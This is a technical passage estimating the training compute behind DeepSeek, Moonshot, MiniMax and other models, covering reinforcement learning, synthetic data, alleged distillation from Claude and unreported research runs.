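Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2N FLOP. The reference copy's forward pass takes another 2N, and training on the token takes the usual 6N. That makes 10N per token, or 370 billion FLOP for a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters, compared with 222 billion in pre-training.

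Other recipes need different passes. In the table, N is the number of active parameters in whichever model does the work.

| Pass | FLOP per token | Used for R1-Zero? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generating the answer | 2N | Yes |
| Reference model reads the answer | 2N | Yes |
| Training on the answer | 6N | Yes |
| Reward model reads the answer | 2N | No, a program did the grading |
| Value model reads the answer and trains on it | 8N | No |

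PPO, an older and widely used algorithm, needs a value model to predict the final grade from an unfinished answer. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, instead uses the average grade of a group of answers to the same question. This nearly halves the arithmetic per token.

A reward model grades answers that a simple program can't check, such as creative writing. DeepSeek used two late in R1's training, both with the same architecture as R1. One scored helpfulness from the final summary alone, while the other scored the safety of the whole answer, including the reasoning. A compute estimate that counts every token for both models would therefore be too high.

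The 10N rule leaves out attention, which with V3's design adds about 27 percent for an 8,000-token answer and a larger percentage for longer ones. It also leaves out some smaller items. Reading the question takes 2N per token, but R1's mathematics questions averaged only 122 tokens. DeepSeek also sped up generation by having V3's extra prediction module draft tokens for the main model to check, so rejected drafts used some compute without appearing in any answer.

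### How many tokens R1-Zero generated

Turning the rule into a total requires the number of training steps, questions per step, answers per question and tokens per answer. DeepSeek gives the first three for R1-Zero. The model trained for 10,400 steps and generated 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

The paper shows the average answer length only in a chart, but it states that the limit was 32,768 tokens per answer until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that. The table below uses several possible averages. The last column divides the FLOP by the most that DeepSeek's 512 H800s could have done in the reported 198 hours.

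| Average answer length | Tokens generated | FLOP at 10N per token | Implied utilization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 tokens | 21 billion | 0.8 × 10^22 | 2.2% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43 billion | 1.6 × 10^22 | 4.4% |
| 16,000 tokens | 85 billion | 3.2 × 10^22 | 8.7% |
| Every answer at the limit | 211 billion | 7.8 × 10^22 | 22% |

An average answer length between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens seems most likely. R1-Zero's answers were short early in training and grew to thousands of tokens as it learned to check its work. The fine-tuning examples that DeepSeek later generated with a more advanced model averaged about 6,100 tokens in mathematics and 7,400 in coding. Counting attention would raise the figures in the 8,000-token row to about 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP and 5.5 percent utilization.

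DeepSeek's figures for the size of the question set are hard to reconcile. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, which uses about 333,000 questions. DeepSeek says this was 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions. But it lists only 80,000 to 90,000 reasoning questions for R1, so R1-Zero may have used a larger set. The estimate above doesn't depend on the size of the set, because it is based on the number of answers rather than the number of distinct questions.

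An outsider can't do even this much for R1 itself, because DeepSeek says the last round of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps but gives no step count for the round before it. The reported GPU-hours are therefore the better starting point for estimating R1's total.

### 147,000 GPU-hours

DeepSeek first published the R1 paper in January 2025 without any training cost. It added the cost in supplementary material to the version that appeared in the journal *Nature* that September:

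- R1-Zero: 512 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours ($202,000)
- Creating fine-tuning data: 5,000 GPU-hours ($10,000)
- R1: 512 chips for about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours ($82,000)
- Total: 147,000 GPU-hours ($294,000)

As with V3, the dollar figures assume a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The hours are approximate too. DeepSeek gives R1's training time as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four full days would be 96 hours and would add about $16,000 to the estimate.

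Press coverage often attributed the whole $294,000 to the R1 run alone. A Reuters story carried by CTV News reported that R1 cost $294,000 and that DeepSeek trained it for 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, that run would cost only $82,000. Most of the difference is the cost of training R1-Zero, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the $294,000.

Treating $294,000 as the cost of the whole model is a bigger mistake, because it leaves out the base model, V3. The subtitle of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says DeepSeek made the model for $300,000, although the article explains that this came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Based on DeepSeek's own GPU hours, V3's pre-training and context extension cost $5.57 million, and R1's $294,000 brings the total to about $5.86 million.

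R1's extra training took about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as V3's training. The percentage was smaller for FLOP, because reinforcement learning gets fewer FLOP out of each GPU-hour than pretraining does.

### From GPU-hours to FLOP

A chip can process thousands of tokens at once in pre-training because the text already exists. When generating text, the model must finish each token before starting the next one in the same answer. The chip repeatedly rereads parameters from memory and does only a little arithmetic with each, so memory speed often limits it more than computing speed does.

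If R1-Zero's answers averaged 8,000 tokens, each chip averaged about 117 generated tokens per second, including the time spent training on them. In pre-training, each of V3's chips processed about 1,540 tokens per second. R1-Zero needed more arithmetic per token, but that accounts for less than a factor of two of the 13-fold difference.

The rest of the procedure also wastes time. A few very long answers can hold up a batch after most are complete. DeepSeek's software moved one model out of the chips' memory and loaded the next between generation, scoring and training. Running code against tests was also slow, so DeepSeek did it alongside other work.

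Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning than for pre-training for this reason, but their article gives two different ranges. The main text has 5 to 20 percent. The appendix has 1 to 10 percent, as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the distribution used in their simulation. Applied to all 147,000 GPU-hours, with the H800's 16-bit peak, these assumptions give:

| Assumed utilization | FLOP | Relative to V3's 6ND estimate |
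| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5 × 10^22 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 5.2 × 10^22 | 1.6% |
| 20% | 10.5 × 10^22 | 3.2% |

The appendix's range fits R1-Zero better. Answers averaging 4,000 to 8,000 tokens imply utilization of roughly 2 to 6 percent, including attention. Utilization would have reached 20 percent only if nearly every answer had run to the length limit or attention had made up much of the arithmetic.

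These figures treat all 147,000 GPU-hours as reinforcement learning, but R1's share of 41,000 also included fine-tuning, which takes the usual 6N FLOP per token. DeepSeek's main fine-tuning set had 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens. Two or three passes over it would take 1.9 to 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of V3's pre-training. Even at 15 percent utilization, fine-tuning would take little more than 5,000 of the 41,000 GPU-hours.

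Whichever range is right, R1's training adds at most 3 percent to V3's 6ND estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 13 percent that attention adds to V3's pre-training compute.

### What the $294,000 excludes

The 147,000 GPU-hours don't include training V3's base model or preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-parameter model using Nvidia A100 chips. DeepSeek gives no hours for those experiments. The cost table also has no entry for the paper's smaller models, including a version of R1-Zero based on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and six models fine-tuned on R1's data.

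Some of the compute is hard to assign to one model. DeepSeek used V3 to clean up R1-Zero's answers, to judge whether some answers were correct and to write reasoning for other tasks. But the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that V3's post-training had used a model from the R1 series as a teacher. V3's 5,000 post-training GPU-hours are too few to include training a teacher like R1, so that teacher's compute is almost certainly missing from both models' published totals.

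There is a further complication in R1's ancestry. DeepSeek did not turn R1-Zero into R1 by training it further. The process was:

1. Fine-tune V3's base model on thousands of cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero, then apply reinforcement learning.
2. Use the resulting model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, and add about 200,000 examples of other kinds.
3. Fine-tune V3's base model again, this time on all 800,000 examples.
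4. Apply 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning to produce R1.

R1 is therefore V3's base model trained through only the last two steps. R1-Zero and the model from step 1 influenced R1 through the text they generated. If each of the final 1,700 training steps took as long as R1-Zero's average step, about 68 seconds, the last two steps of the pipeline used roughly 20,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours. Anyone reconstructing R1's training from its released weights would miss most of the reinforcement learning that led to it.

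### Larger budgets after R1

Chinese developers have spent more on reinforcement learning since then, but they report it in different ways. MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning took 258,048 H800 GPU-hours, 1.75 times R1's total, and would cost about $516,000 at $2 an hour. At 1 to 20 percent utilization, its compute would be between 0.9 × 10^22 and 18 × 10^22 FLOP.

DeepSeek says that the post-training compute budget for V3.2, released in December 2025, exceeded 10 percent of the pre-training cost, but it does not give the number of GPU hours.

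| Model | Post-training reported | Relative to pre-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% of the hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5.5% of V3's hours |
| MiniMax-M1 | 258,048 GPU-hours, reinforcement learning only | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | no hours given | more than 10% of the cost |

"Cost" could mean chip time or FLOP, and the two readings give very different estimates. If DeepSeek means chip time, 10 percent of V3's pre-training is 266,000 GPU-hours. At 1 to 10 percent utilization, that yields 0.9 × 10^22 to 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP, at most 3 percent of V3's pre-training FLOP. If DeepSeek means FLOP, post-training took at least 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. At 10 percent utilization, that would take more than 900,000 GPU-hours, about a third of V3's pre-training hours.

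The 10 percent is more naturally read as a share of chip time, since DeepSeek has always stated its training costs in GPU-hours. Adding 10 percent to V3.2's 6ND figure is therefore probably too much, unless the true budget was well above the stated minimum.

### Specialists distilled into one model

With V4, DeepSeek replaced the last mixed round of reinforcement learning with distillation from its specialist models. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the specialists' reinforcement learning used GRPO, as R1's had. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different domains and, because V4 offers three levels of reasoning effort, for different reasoning lengths.

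It then combined more than ten of these specialists, the "teachers", into one "student" model by "on-policy distillation". Unlike in ordinary distillation, the student writes the text itself:

1. The student answers a question, taking 2N FLOP per token.
2. A teacher, such as the mathematics specialist, reads the answer and calculates its own probabilities for every possible next token at each position. This takes another 2N.
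3. The software adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, taking 6N.

The total is again 10N per token, or 490 billion FLOP for V4-Pro, assuming its teachers are the same size as it is. DeepSeek's formula sums the differences from all the teachers, so the total would be 28N if ten teachers processed every answer. But the software sorts the training answers by teacher, which suggests that each answer normally goes to only one teacher.

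Grading now takes more compute too. For tasks without a simple check, V4 writes out a judgment of each of its own answers, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train it to grade as well. Each token of a judgment adds at least another 2N FLOPs, and a count of answers doesn't include these tokens.

DeepSeek's description of V4's post-training gives no total for tokens or GPU-hours, so any total is hypothetical. If ten specialists each generated 43 billion tokens, as R1-Zero did in the example with 8,000-token answers, their reinforcement learning would take about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2 percent of V4-Pro's pre-training. To reach 10 percent, the models would have to process about 2 trillion tokens in this way, which is about 50 times as many as R1-Zero generated in the example and equal to 20 million answers of 100,000 tokens each.

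Totals of that size are plausible for agent tasks, in which a model takes a long series of actions, such as running programs and editing files. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because checking the results took too long. For V4, it built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, each an isolated computer environment where the model can try things out. The computation in the sandboxes usually isn't counted as training compute, but AI chips may sit idle while waiting for it to finish.

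Moonshot uses a similar recipe for Kimi K3. The newsletter genaiassembling reports that Moonshot trained nine teacher models, covering three domains at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one model. Research notes on Hugging Face list the same steps, plus a round of fine-tuning before the teachers were trained.

The number of sandboxes gives a rough sense of the scale of K3's reinforcement learning. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a technical newsletter article, describes reinforcement learning in 51 million of them, while genaiassembling says that the total of 51.2 million covers evaluation as well as training. Suppose that each sandbox hosted one attempt at a task and that each token took 10N FLOP. If K3's pre-training used as many tokens as V4-Pro's, the results would be:

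- 10,000 tokens per attempt: 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2.6 percent of pre-training
- 50,000 tokens per attempt: 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 13 percent of pre-training

The calculation mainly shows that reinforcement learning on this scale could add noticeably to the total, which was hardly possible with R1. Neither figure is a real estimate of K3's post-training, because some sandboxes served only for evaluation, an attempt may need more than one sandbox, and many reasoning tasks need none.

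For both V4 and K3, the distilled model's weights don't show how many specialists the developer trained or how long it trained them. The specialists and the student can all have the same architecture, so the student's parameter count can be the same whether there were ten specialists or one. An estimator who assumed a single round of reinforcement learning could undercount post-training compute by a factor of ten.

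*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the model's post-training as a larger version of V4's recipe, with automated task production but no new algorithm. Post-training compute can therefore grow a lot from one release to the next while the description of the method barely changes.

### Whether pre-training still dominates

Pre-training probably still accounts for most of the FLOP in the final training run. For R1, the share is at least 97 percent if R1-Zero and the intermediate models count as part of the run. For V3.2, it is probably above 90 percent, because DeepSeek would be unlikely to write "exceeding 10%" if post-training had used several times that. For V4-Pro, post-training would have needed about 20 trillion rollout tokens to match pre-training, which is more than half of the 33 trillion tokens used in pre-training. No published figure rules this out, but generating that much text would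 take an enormous amount of chip time.

Pre-training's share of chip time is less certain. If reinforcement learning ran at 5 percent utilization, each FLOP would take seven times as much chip time as in pre-training at V3's 35 percent. Post-training that used 10 percent as many FLOP as pre-training would then need 70 percent as many GPU-hours. In that case, a 6ND estimate could cover 91 percent of the final run's FLOP but only 59 percent of its chip time.

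For comparison, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model from outside China whose developers publish the training data and code along with the weights. Pre-training took most of the GPU-hours, and post-training lasted about nine days. The developers ran each post-training stage several times with different settings because they had less theory to guide them than in pre-training. Testing intermediate versions also took a larger share of the compute than before because reasoning models produce long answers. A count of rollouts in the successful run would miss both the repeated runs and the tests.

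For models like V4-Pro, treating 6ND as a minimum for the final run is therefore safer than adding a fixed percentage for post-training. If V4-Pro's post-training used 2 to 10 percent as many FLOP as its pre-training, the total would rise from 9.7 × 10^24 to between 9.9 × 10^24 and 10.7 × 10^24 FLOP, before any correction for attention. Those percentages are illustrative, and an outsider would need the number of rollout tokens, including those for the specialists, to estimate the actual share.

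## Compute spent on generating training data

Outside reinforcement learning, developers also commonly have existing models rewrite documents or compose problems with solutions before a pre-training run. This synthetic data requires compute twice, once when a model generates it and again when another model trains on it. A 6ND estimate includes only the training compute, so two models with the same N and D get the same estimate even if one trained entirely on human-written data and the other entirely on synthetic data.

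### The cost of writing a token

Writing a token takes one forward pass, and so does reading a token of the prompt:

Generation compute ≈ 2 × generator's active parameters × (tokens written + prompt tokens read)

Both token counts include attempts that the developer throws away. Like 6ND, the formula leaves out attention.

Suppose a model with 32 billion active parameters generates the text and the developer keeps 1 trillion tokens of it. The table's last column compares the generation compute with that of a 3 × 10^24 FLOP pre-training run, about the size of Kimi K2's.

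| Activity | FLOP | Relative to pre-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing, all attempts kept, short prompts | 0.6 × 10^23 | 2% |
| Writing, all attempts kept, prompts as long as the output | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4% |
| Writing, nine in ten attempts discarded, short prompts | 6.4 × 10^23 | 21% |
| Training a 32-billion-active model on the kept tokens | 1.9 × 10^23 | 6%, already in 6ND |

Generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it if the generator and the model being trained are the same size. A larger generator or a stricter filter can make generation take more compute than training. If the filter discards nine in ten attempts, generation takes more than three times as much compute as training, even with models of the same size.

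Generating data can take a much larger share of chip time than of FLOP, because utilization is lower in generation than in training. At 10 percent utilization, within the range Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, generating the text in the third row would take 1.8 million H800-hours, two-thirds of what DeepSeek-V3's whole pre-training took. Bulk rewriting might reach higher utilization, since short, independent documents are easy to process together.

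Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in the Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the project used millions of GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, plus cloud credits, for synthetic data. Frontier's chips differ from DeepSeek's, so these hours aren't directly comparable with DeepSeek-V3's 2.66 million GPU-hours.

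### What Chinese developers disclose

Moonshot describes its methods in some detail but gives few quantities. According to *Kimi K2*, a language model rewrote factual documents in varied styles and from different perspectives, handling long texts in chunks. Moonshot then compared each new version with its source to check that the meaning was preserved. It also rewrote mathematical documents in the style of study notes and translated good mathematical material into English.

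Moonshot's test of rewriting on an early version of K2 shows how much 6ND can miss. All three versions of the test trained on ten passes' worth of text, or 60N FLOP for each token of the original. If the rewriting model was as large as K2 and each new version was as long as the original, reading and rewriting took another 4N per token per version:

- Ten passes over the original: 60N for training, nothing for rewriting
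- Ten passes over one rewritten version: 60N for training, 4N for rewriting
- One pass over each of ten rewritten versions: 60N for training, 40N for rewriting

The third approach gave the best accuracy, but it took two-thirds more compute than the first, even though the 6ND estimate is the same for both. The first rewrite produced most of the improvement and added only 7 percent to the compute. Moonshot rewrote its large collections of factual text at most twice.

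In its account of the rewriting, Moonshot doesn't say which model it used or what share of K2's 15.5 trillion tokens came from rewriting. If the share was a tenth and the model was K2's size, the rewriting took about 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7 percent of K2's pre-training compute. A model with a tenth as many active parameters would have used less than 1 percent.

For post-training, Moonshot built a pipeline that generates tools, agents and tasks, then records the agents attempting the tasks in simulated and real environments. Moonshot aimed to keep only interactions it could verify as correct, so the compute includes failed attempts that are missing from the dataset. The total may still be small compared with pre-training. For example, keeping one million recordings of 20,000 tokens each and discarding nine in ten attempts would take about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP on a model of K2's size, or 0.4 percent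 of K2's pre-training compute. Any language models used to simulate the environments would add to that.

DeepSeek was warier of synthetic text in pre-training V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes filtering out model-written content that added little information, including the output of weaker models and poor machine translation. DeepSeek calls such text "implicit duplication" because it mostly restates what the corpus already contains, and warns that it may do harm over a long training run. DeepSeek also avoided synthesizing multimodal data on a large scale.

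This doesn't necessarily contradict Moonshot's results, because Moonshot rewrote selected documents and checked the output, while DeepSeek was removing low-value machine-generated text that had ended up in its corpus. DeepSeek also says it is exploring ways to improve data with models, in preparation for large-scale synthesis. For post-training, it already used large automated pipelines to synthesize data and build environments.

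Filtering also uses compute, because a model has to read each document it scores. DeepSeek used SmolVLM, a small vision-language model, to grade documents that mix text and images. If the grader had 2 billion parameters and read all the multimodal data, an eighth of the corpus, once, that would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5 percent of V4.1-Flash's pre-training compute. Grading documents that were then rejected would add to this, but their tokens are not counted in D.

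DeepSeek reported that creating R1's fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours, but developers rarely publish such figures. Without one, an outsider estimating the compute needs the generating model's size, the number of tokens it wrote and the share kept, and developers seldom disclose all three.

### Text from another company's model

When a developer trains on text from a competitor's model, the competitor's chips performed most of the computation that produced that text. The American company Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said it had attributed the campaigns to the three companies with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and other evidence. Anthropic isn't a neutral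 party, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gave higher counts for a later period and also named other Chinese companies.

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's active parameter count, so any FLOP estimate has to assume one. The table uses 100 billion purely for illustration, along with Lambert's rough range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. It counts 2 FLOP per active parameter for every input and output token.

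| Company | Period | Exchanges alleged | FLOP to generate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax | disclosed February 2026 | 13 million | 2.6 to 6.5 × 10^22 |
| Moonshot | disclosed February 2026 | 3.4 million | 0.7 to 1.7 × 10^22 |
| DeepSeek | disclosed February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.03 to 0.08 × 10^22 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 30 to 76 × 10^22 |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 4.6 to 12 × 10^22 |
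| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 2.4 to 6.1 × 10^22 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 0.7 to 1.7 × 10^22 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 0.08 to 0.2 × 10^22 |

The exchanges disclosed in February come to between 3 × 10^22 and 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1 to 3 percent of a 3 × 10^24 FLOP pre-training run. Every figure in the last column would be ten times higher if Claude had 1 trillion active parameters. The figures could also be too high, because an agent session often resends the same history with each request, and a provider that stores its computation for that history doesn't have to repeat it.

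Some exchanges may not have produced new training text. Anthropic says most of Zhipu's were for cleaning up material Zhipu had already collected. Counts from different disclosures can also overlap. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports an earlier figure of nearly 29 million for April to June, which shouldn't be added to the 151 million.

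The dispute widened in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. In *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, Chow (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3, and joked that training a frontier model in that time would be a Guinness record. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the claim lacked evidence.

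China's Ministry of Commerce also called the accusations baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Xia's timing argument is a good reply to the claim about Fable, at least for pre-training, but it doesn't address the allegations in Anthropic's September report, which mainly concern the older Opus models.

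### Why the FLOP figure understates the value

The figures in the table cover only the compute used to run Claude. They exclude the compute Anthropic used to train it, even though that training produced the abilities a distiller wants.

Distillation can transfer capabilities with little compute, as DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 shows. Generating the 4.3 billion tokens of R1's main fine-tuning set took about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP, excluding discarded attempts. This is about one ten-thousandth of the compute used to pre-train V3. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on this data scored 72.6 percent on the AIME mathematics exam, compared with R1's 79.8 percent. Epoch AI calculates that distillation from R1 replaced several orders of magnitude of pre-training compute on MATH, another set of mathematics problems. The saving was only several-fold on a set of graduate-level science questions.

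Epoch tentatively guesses that the saving is also several-fold across a broad range of abilities. Suppose a developer could use 3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a level that would otherwise take 9 × 10^24. The 6 × 10^24 FLOP saved would be roughly 70 to 180 times the compute of all the exchanges disclosed in February.

The number of tokens is also a poor guide to their value in training. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. A grade may be only a few tokens long, but it can determine how the software adjusts the model after an answer thousands of tokens long.

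The value could also be small. In Interconnects, Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but thinks the 150 to 400 billion tokens collected by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens. Lambert adds that data from a strong teacher sometimes makes a student worse, and that large-scale reinforcement learning still requires the student to generate its own rollouts. Anthropic says distillation can deliver a significant improvement with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. None of this evidence supports a fixed conversion from exchanges to pre-training compute saved.

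### Which model's total it belongs in

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that regulators should count all the compute used to develop a model, including the compute used to create its training data and train teacher models. Otherwise, a developer could train a large teacher, distill it into a small student and report only the student's compute. They call this the "distillation loophole" and criticize guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for allowing it. The European Commission's draft guidelines also count the compute used to train teachers.

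Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted cost of about $6 million excludes the training of its R1-series teacher. If that teacher took about as many GPU-hours to train as R1, roughly 5 percent of V3's, the omission was small. Leaving out the teacher matters far more when it is much larger than the student.

Attributing compute only to the model that generated the data counts each operation once. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on R1's data. If each were also assigned V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training compute, R1 and its six students would together appear to have used 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, seven times what V3's pre-training actually took. Assigning the full amount would also overstate what a student gains from the data. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent on the AIME exam.

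Counting the compute toward both models is reasonable if nobody adds the totals together. A regulator who uses compute as a sign of capability has reason to include the teacher's compute, while an analyst adding up a country's chip use should not count it twice. Both numbers matter for judging whether export controls work. Lambert describes buying a model's outputs as a shortcut to more compute for companies that have money but can't get enough chips, and Anthropic argues that observers mistake the resulting progress for proof that the controls have failed. A 6ND estimate of the student can't settle that argument. The most useful record would separately list the compute used to train the student, the compute used to write its data, and the identity of the teacher.

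Even the broad rule that Casper and colleagues propose would count little of the compute behind Claude's outputs. It covers the compute a developer uses, including queries to outside providers, so it would add something like the small figures in the table to the student's total but not the compute used to train Claude. They suggest estimating unknown compute from market prices, and using separate cost thresholds because bills are easier to audit. Bills would help less if the accounts used to query Claude were fraudulent, as Anthropic alleges.

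Casper and colleagues would exclude the compute used to produce freely available models and data from a developer's total, unless the developer had recently released them itself. That exemption could become more important, because Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects developers to rely increasingly on strong open-weight models as teachers, which removes the need to query Claude or GPT. A developer that runs such a teacher on its own chips uses its own compute to generate the data, but the exemption would leave the teacher's training compute out of its total.

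Some AI-written text enters training data without anyone choosing a teacher model. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu treat this as very weak evidence of distillation, since the model could have learned this from AI-written web pages. Whoever generated those pages spent the compute, and a developer that collects them in a web crawl has no practical way to count it.

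## Experiments, failed runs and unreleased models

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" from both V3's GPU-hours and its $5.576 million cost. A 6ND estimate also excludes this work.

Many people repeated the dollar figure without mentioning this exclusion. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* originally said that the cited numbers were "not yet true". A later correction explains that this was mostly about the public reaction, because DeepSeek had said explicitly that the costs it gave were incomplete.

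### The parts of development compute

Besides generating training data, the research that counts toward development compute has four main parts:

- **Ablations.** Testing one design feature at a time can take little compute. In DeepSeek's tests of its Engram lookup memory, each model took about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of V3's pre-training. A thousand tests of that size would add 10 percent.
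- **Scaling experiments.** The developer trains the same design at several sizes to see whether an improvement lasts as compute grows. Three runs at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent of the final run's compute would add 11 percent, nearly all of it from the largest.
- **Restarted and abandoned runs.** Training becomes unstable or the hardware fails, and the developer goes back to an earlier saved copy or gives up.
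- **Unreleased models.** Some are complete models that the developer decides not to publish. Others are tools, like the language model that DeepSeek used to prepare V4.1-Flash's vision encoder and then discarded.

None of this leaves a measurable trace in the released weights. Each test model has its own parameters, which the developer keeps private or deletes. An ablation affects the released model only through a design choice, such as using six experts per token, and the configuration file would list six whether DeepSeek had tried two options or two hundred. After a rollback, training continues from the earlier copy, so the final parameters don't include adjustments from the discarded steps.

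### SemiAnalysis on the $6 million

On January 31, 2025, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis argued that quoting $6 million as the cost of V3 was like quoting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. The figure left out the costs of owning the hardware, testing new architectures, collecting data and paying staff. SemiAnalysis added that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and wouldn't have needed to raise billions if that were all it took to build its models.

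SemiAnalysis's main example of a missing cost was multi-head latent attention (MLA), a design that greatly reduces the memory a model needs for earlier tokens. It says MLA took a whole DeepSeek team several months and an unstated number of GPU-hours to develop. But DeepSeek had already released MLA in V2, in May 2024, so it is debatable how much of that cost belongs to V3.

SemiAnalysis also made claims about DeepSeek's hardware, with varying support:

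| Claim | Support |
| --- | --- |
| V3's published cost leaves out research | DeepSeek's technical report confirms it |
| High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, invested in 10,000 A100 chips in 2021 | Stated as fact. DeepSeek's R1 paper later confirmed that it used A100s, but not how many |
| DeepSeek has access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s | "We believe", with a reference to the firm's own Accelerator Model |
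| DeepSeek's investment in chips exceeds $500 million | "We are confident" |
| Servers cost about $1.6 billion, and operating them $944 million | "Our analysis" |

The claim that V3's published cost was only part of the total is well documented, but the hardware figures are SemiAnalysis's own estimates. Even if they are right, they don't give the cost of a single model, because by SemiAnalysis's account DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer and also uses them for trading and for answering users' requests. The chips also last for years, so dividing the $500 million by the $5.576 million cost of V3's final run, which gives about 90, overstates how many times more V3's development cost than that run. Spread over four years, the $500 million would be $125 million a year for all of those uses together.

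The compute figure that DeepSeek later published for R1 contradicts another of the article's inferences, if the figure is accurate. SemiAnalysis argued that DeepSeek deliberately left compute out of the R1 paper because the number would have revealed more chips than its public story suggested. The figure, published that September, was 147,000 GPU-hours, with the main runs on 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster that trained V3.

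### Spending records from two stock listings

DeepSeek doesn't publish its research spending, so the best available comparison is the study of MiniMax and Z.ai by Denain and Wu. Their method was:

1. Take each company's spending on research compute from its listing documents. MiniMax spent $141 million from October 2024 to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million from July 2024 to June 2025.
2. List the models that each company released in the same period shifted one quarter later, because most of the spending on a model comes before its release. For MiniMax, that meant models released in 2025.
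3. Find the FLOP for each model's final run, including post-training. Most figures came from Epoch AI's database, and where a company had disclosed too little, Denain and Wu estimated a range. They counted a base model only once if the company also released a fine-tuned version.
4. Convert the FLOP into dollars and divide by the spending from step 1.

The conversion uses this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

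A 3 × 10^24 FLOP run in 16-bit arithmetic would take 843,000 GPU-hours on H800s at full speed. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilization for pre-training, and their midpoint of about 23 percent raises the total to 3.7 million GPU-hours. At $2.12 per GPU-hour, the midpoint of their price range, the run would cost $7.8 million. The cost would be $3.6 million at 35 percent utilization and $1.50 an hour, and $16.9 million at 15 percent and $3.00.

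To combine these uncertainties, Denain and Wu ran a simulation 50,000 times. Each round drew one utilization and one price at random for all the models, and random FLOP values for the models with missing data. Because every model shares the same utilization and price, errors in them don't cancel out. If real utilization was lower than they assumed, every final run cost more than they estimated.

The table gives their results, along with the final-run spending that each share implies.

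| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied spending on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |

The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch estimate. OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either Chinese company, but all three spent most of the money on something other than final runs. This other spending included experiments, generated data and models that the companies never released.

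### How reliable the shares are

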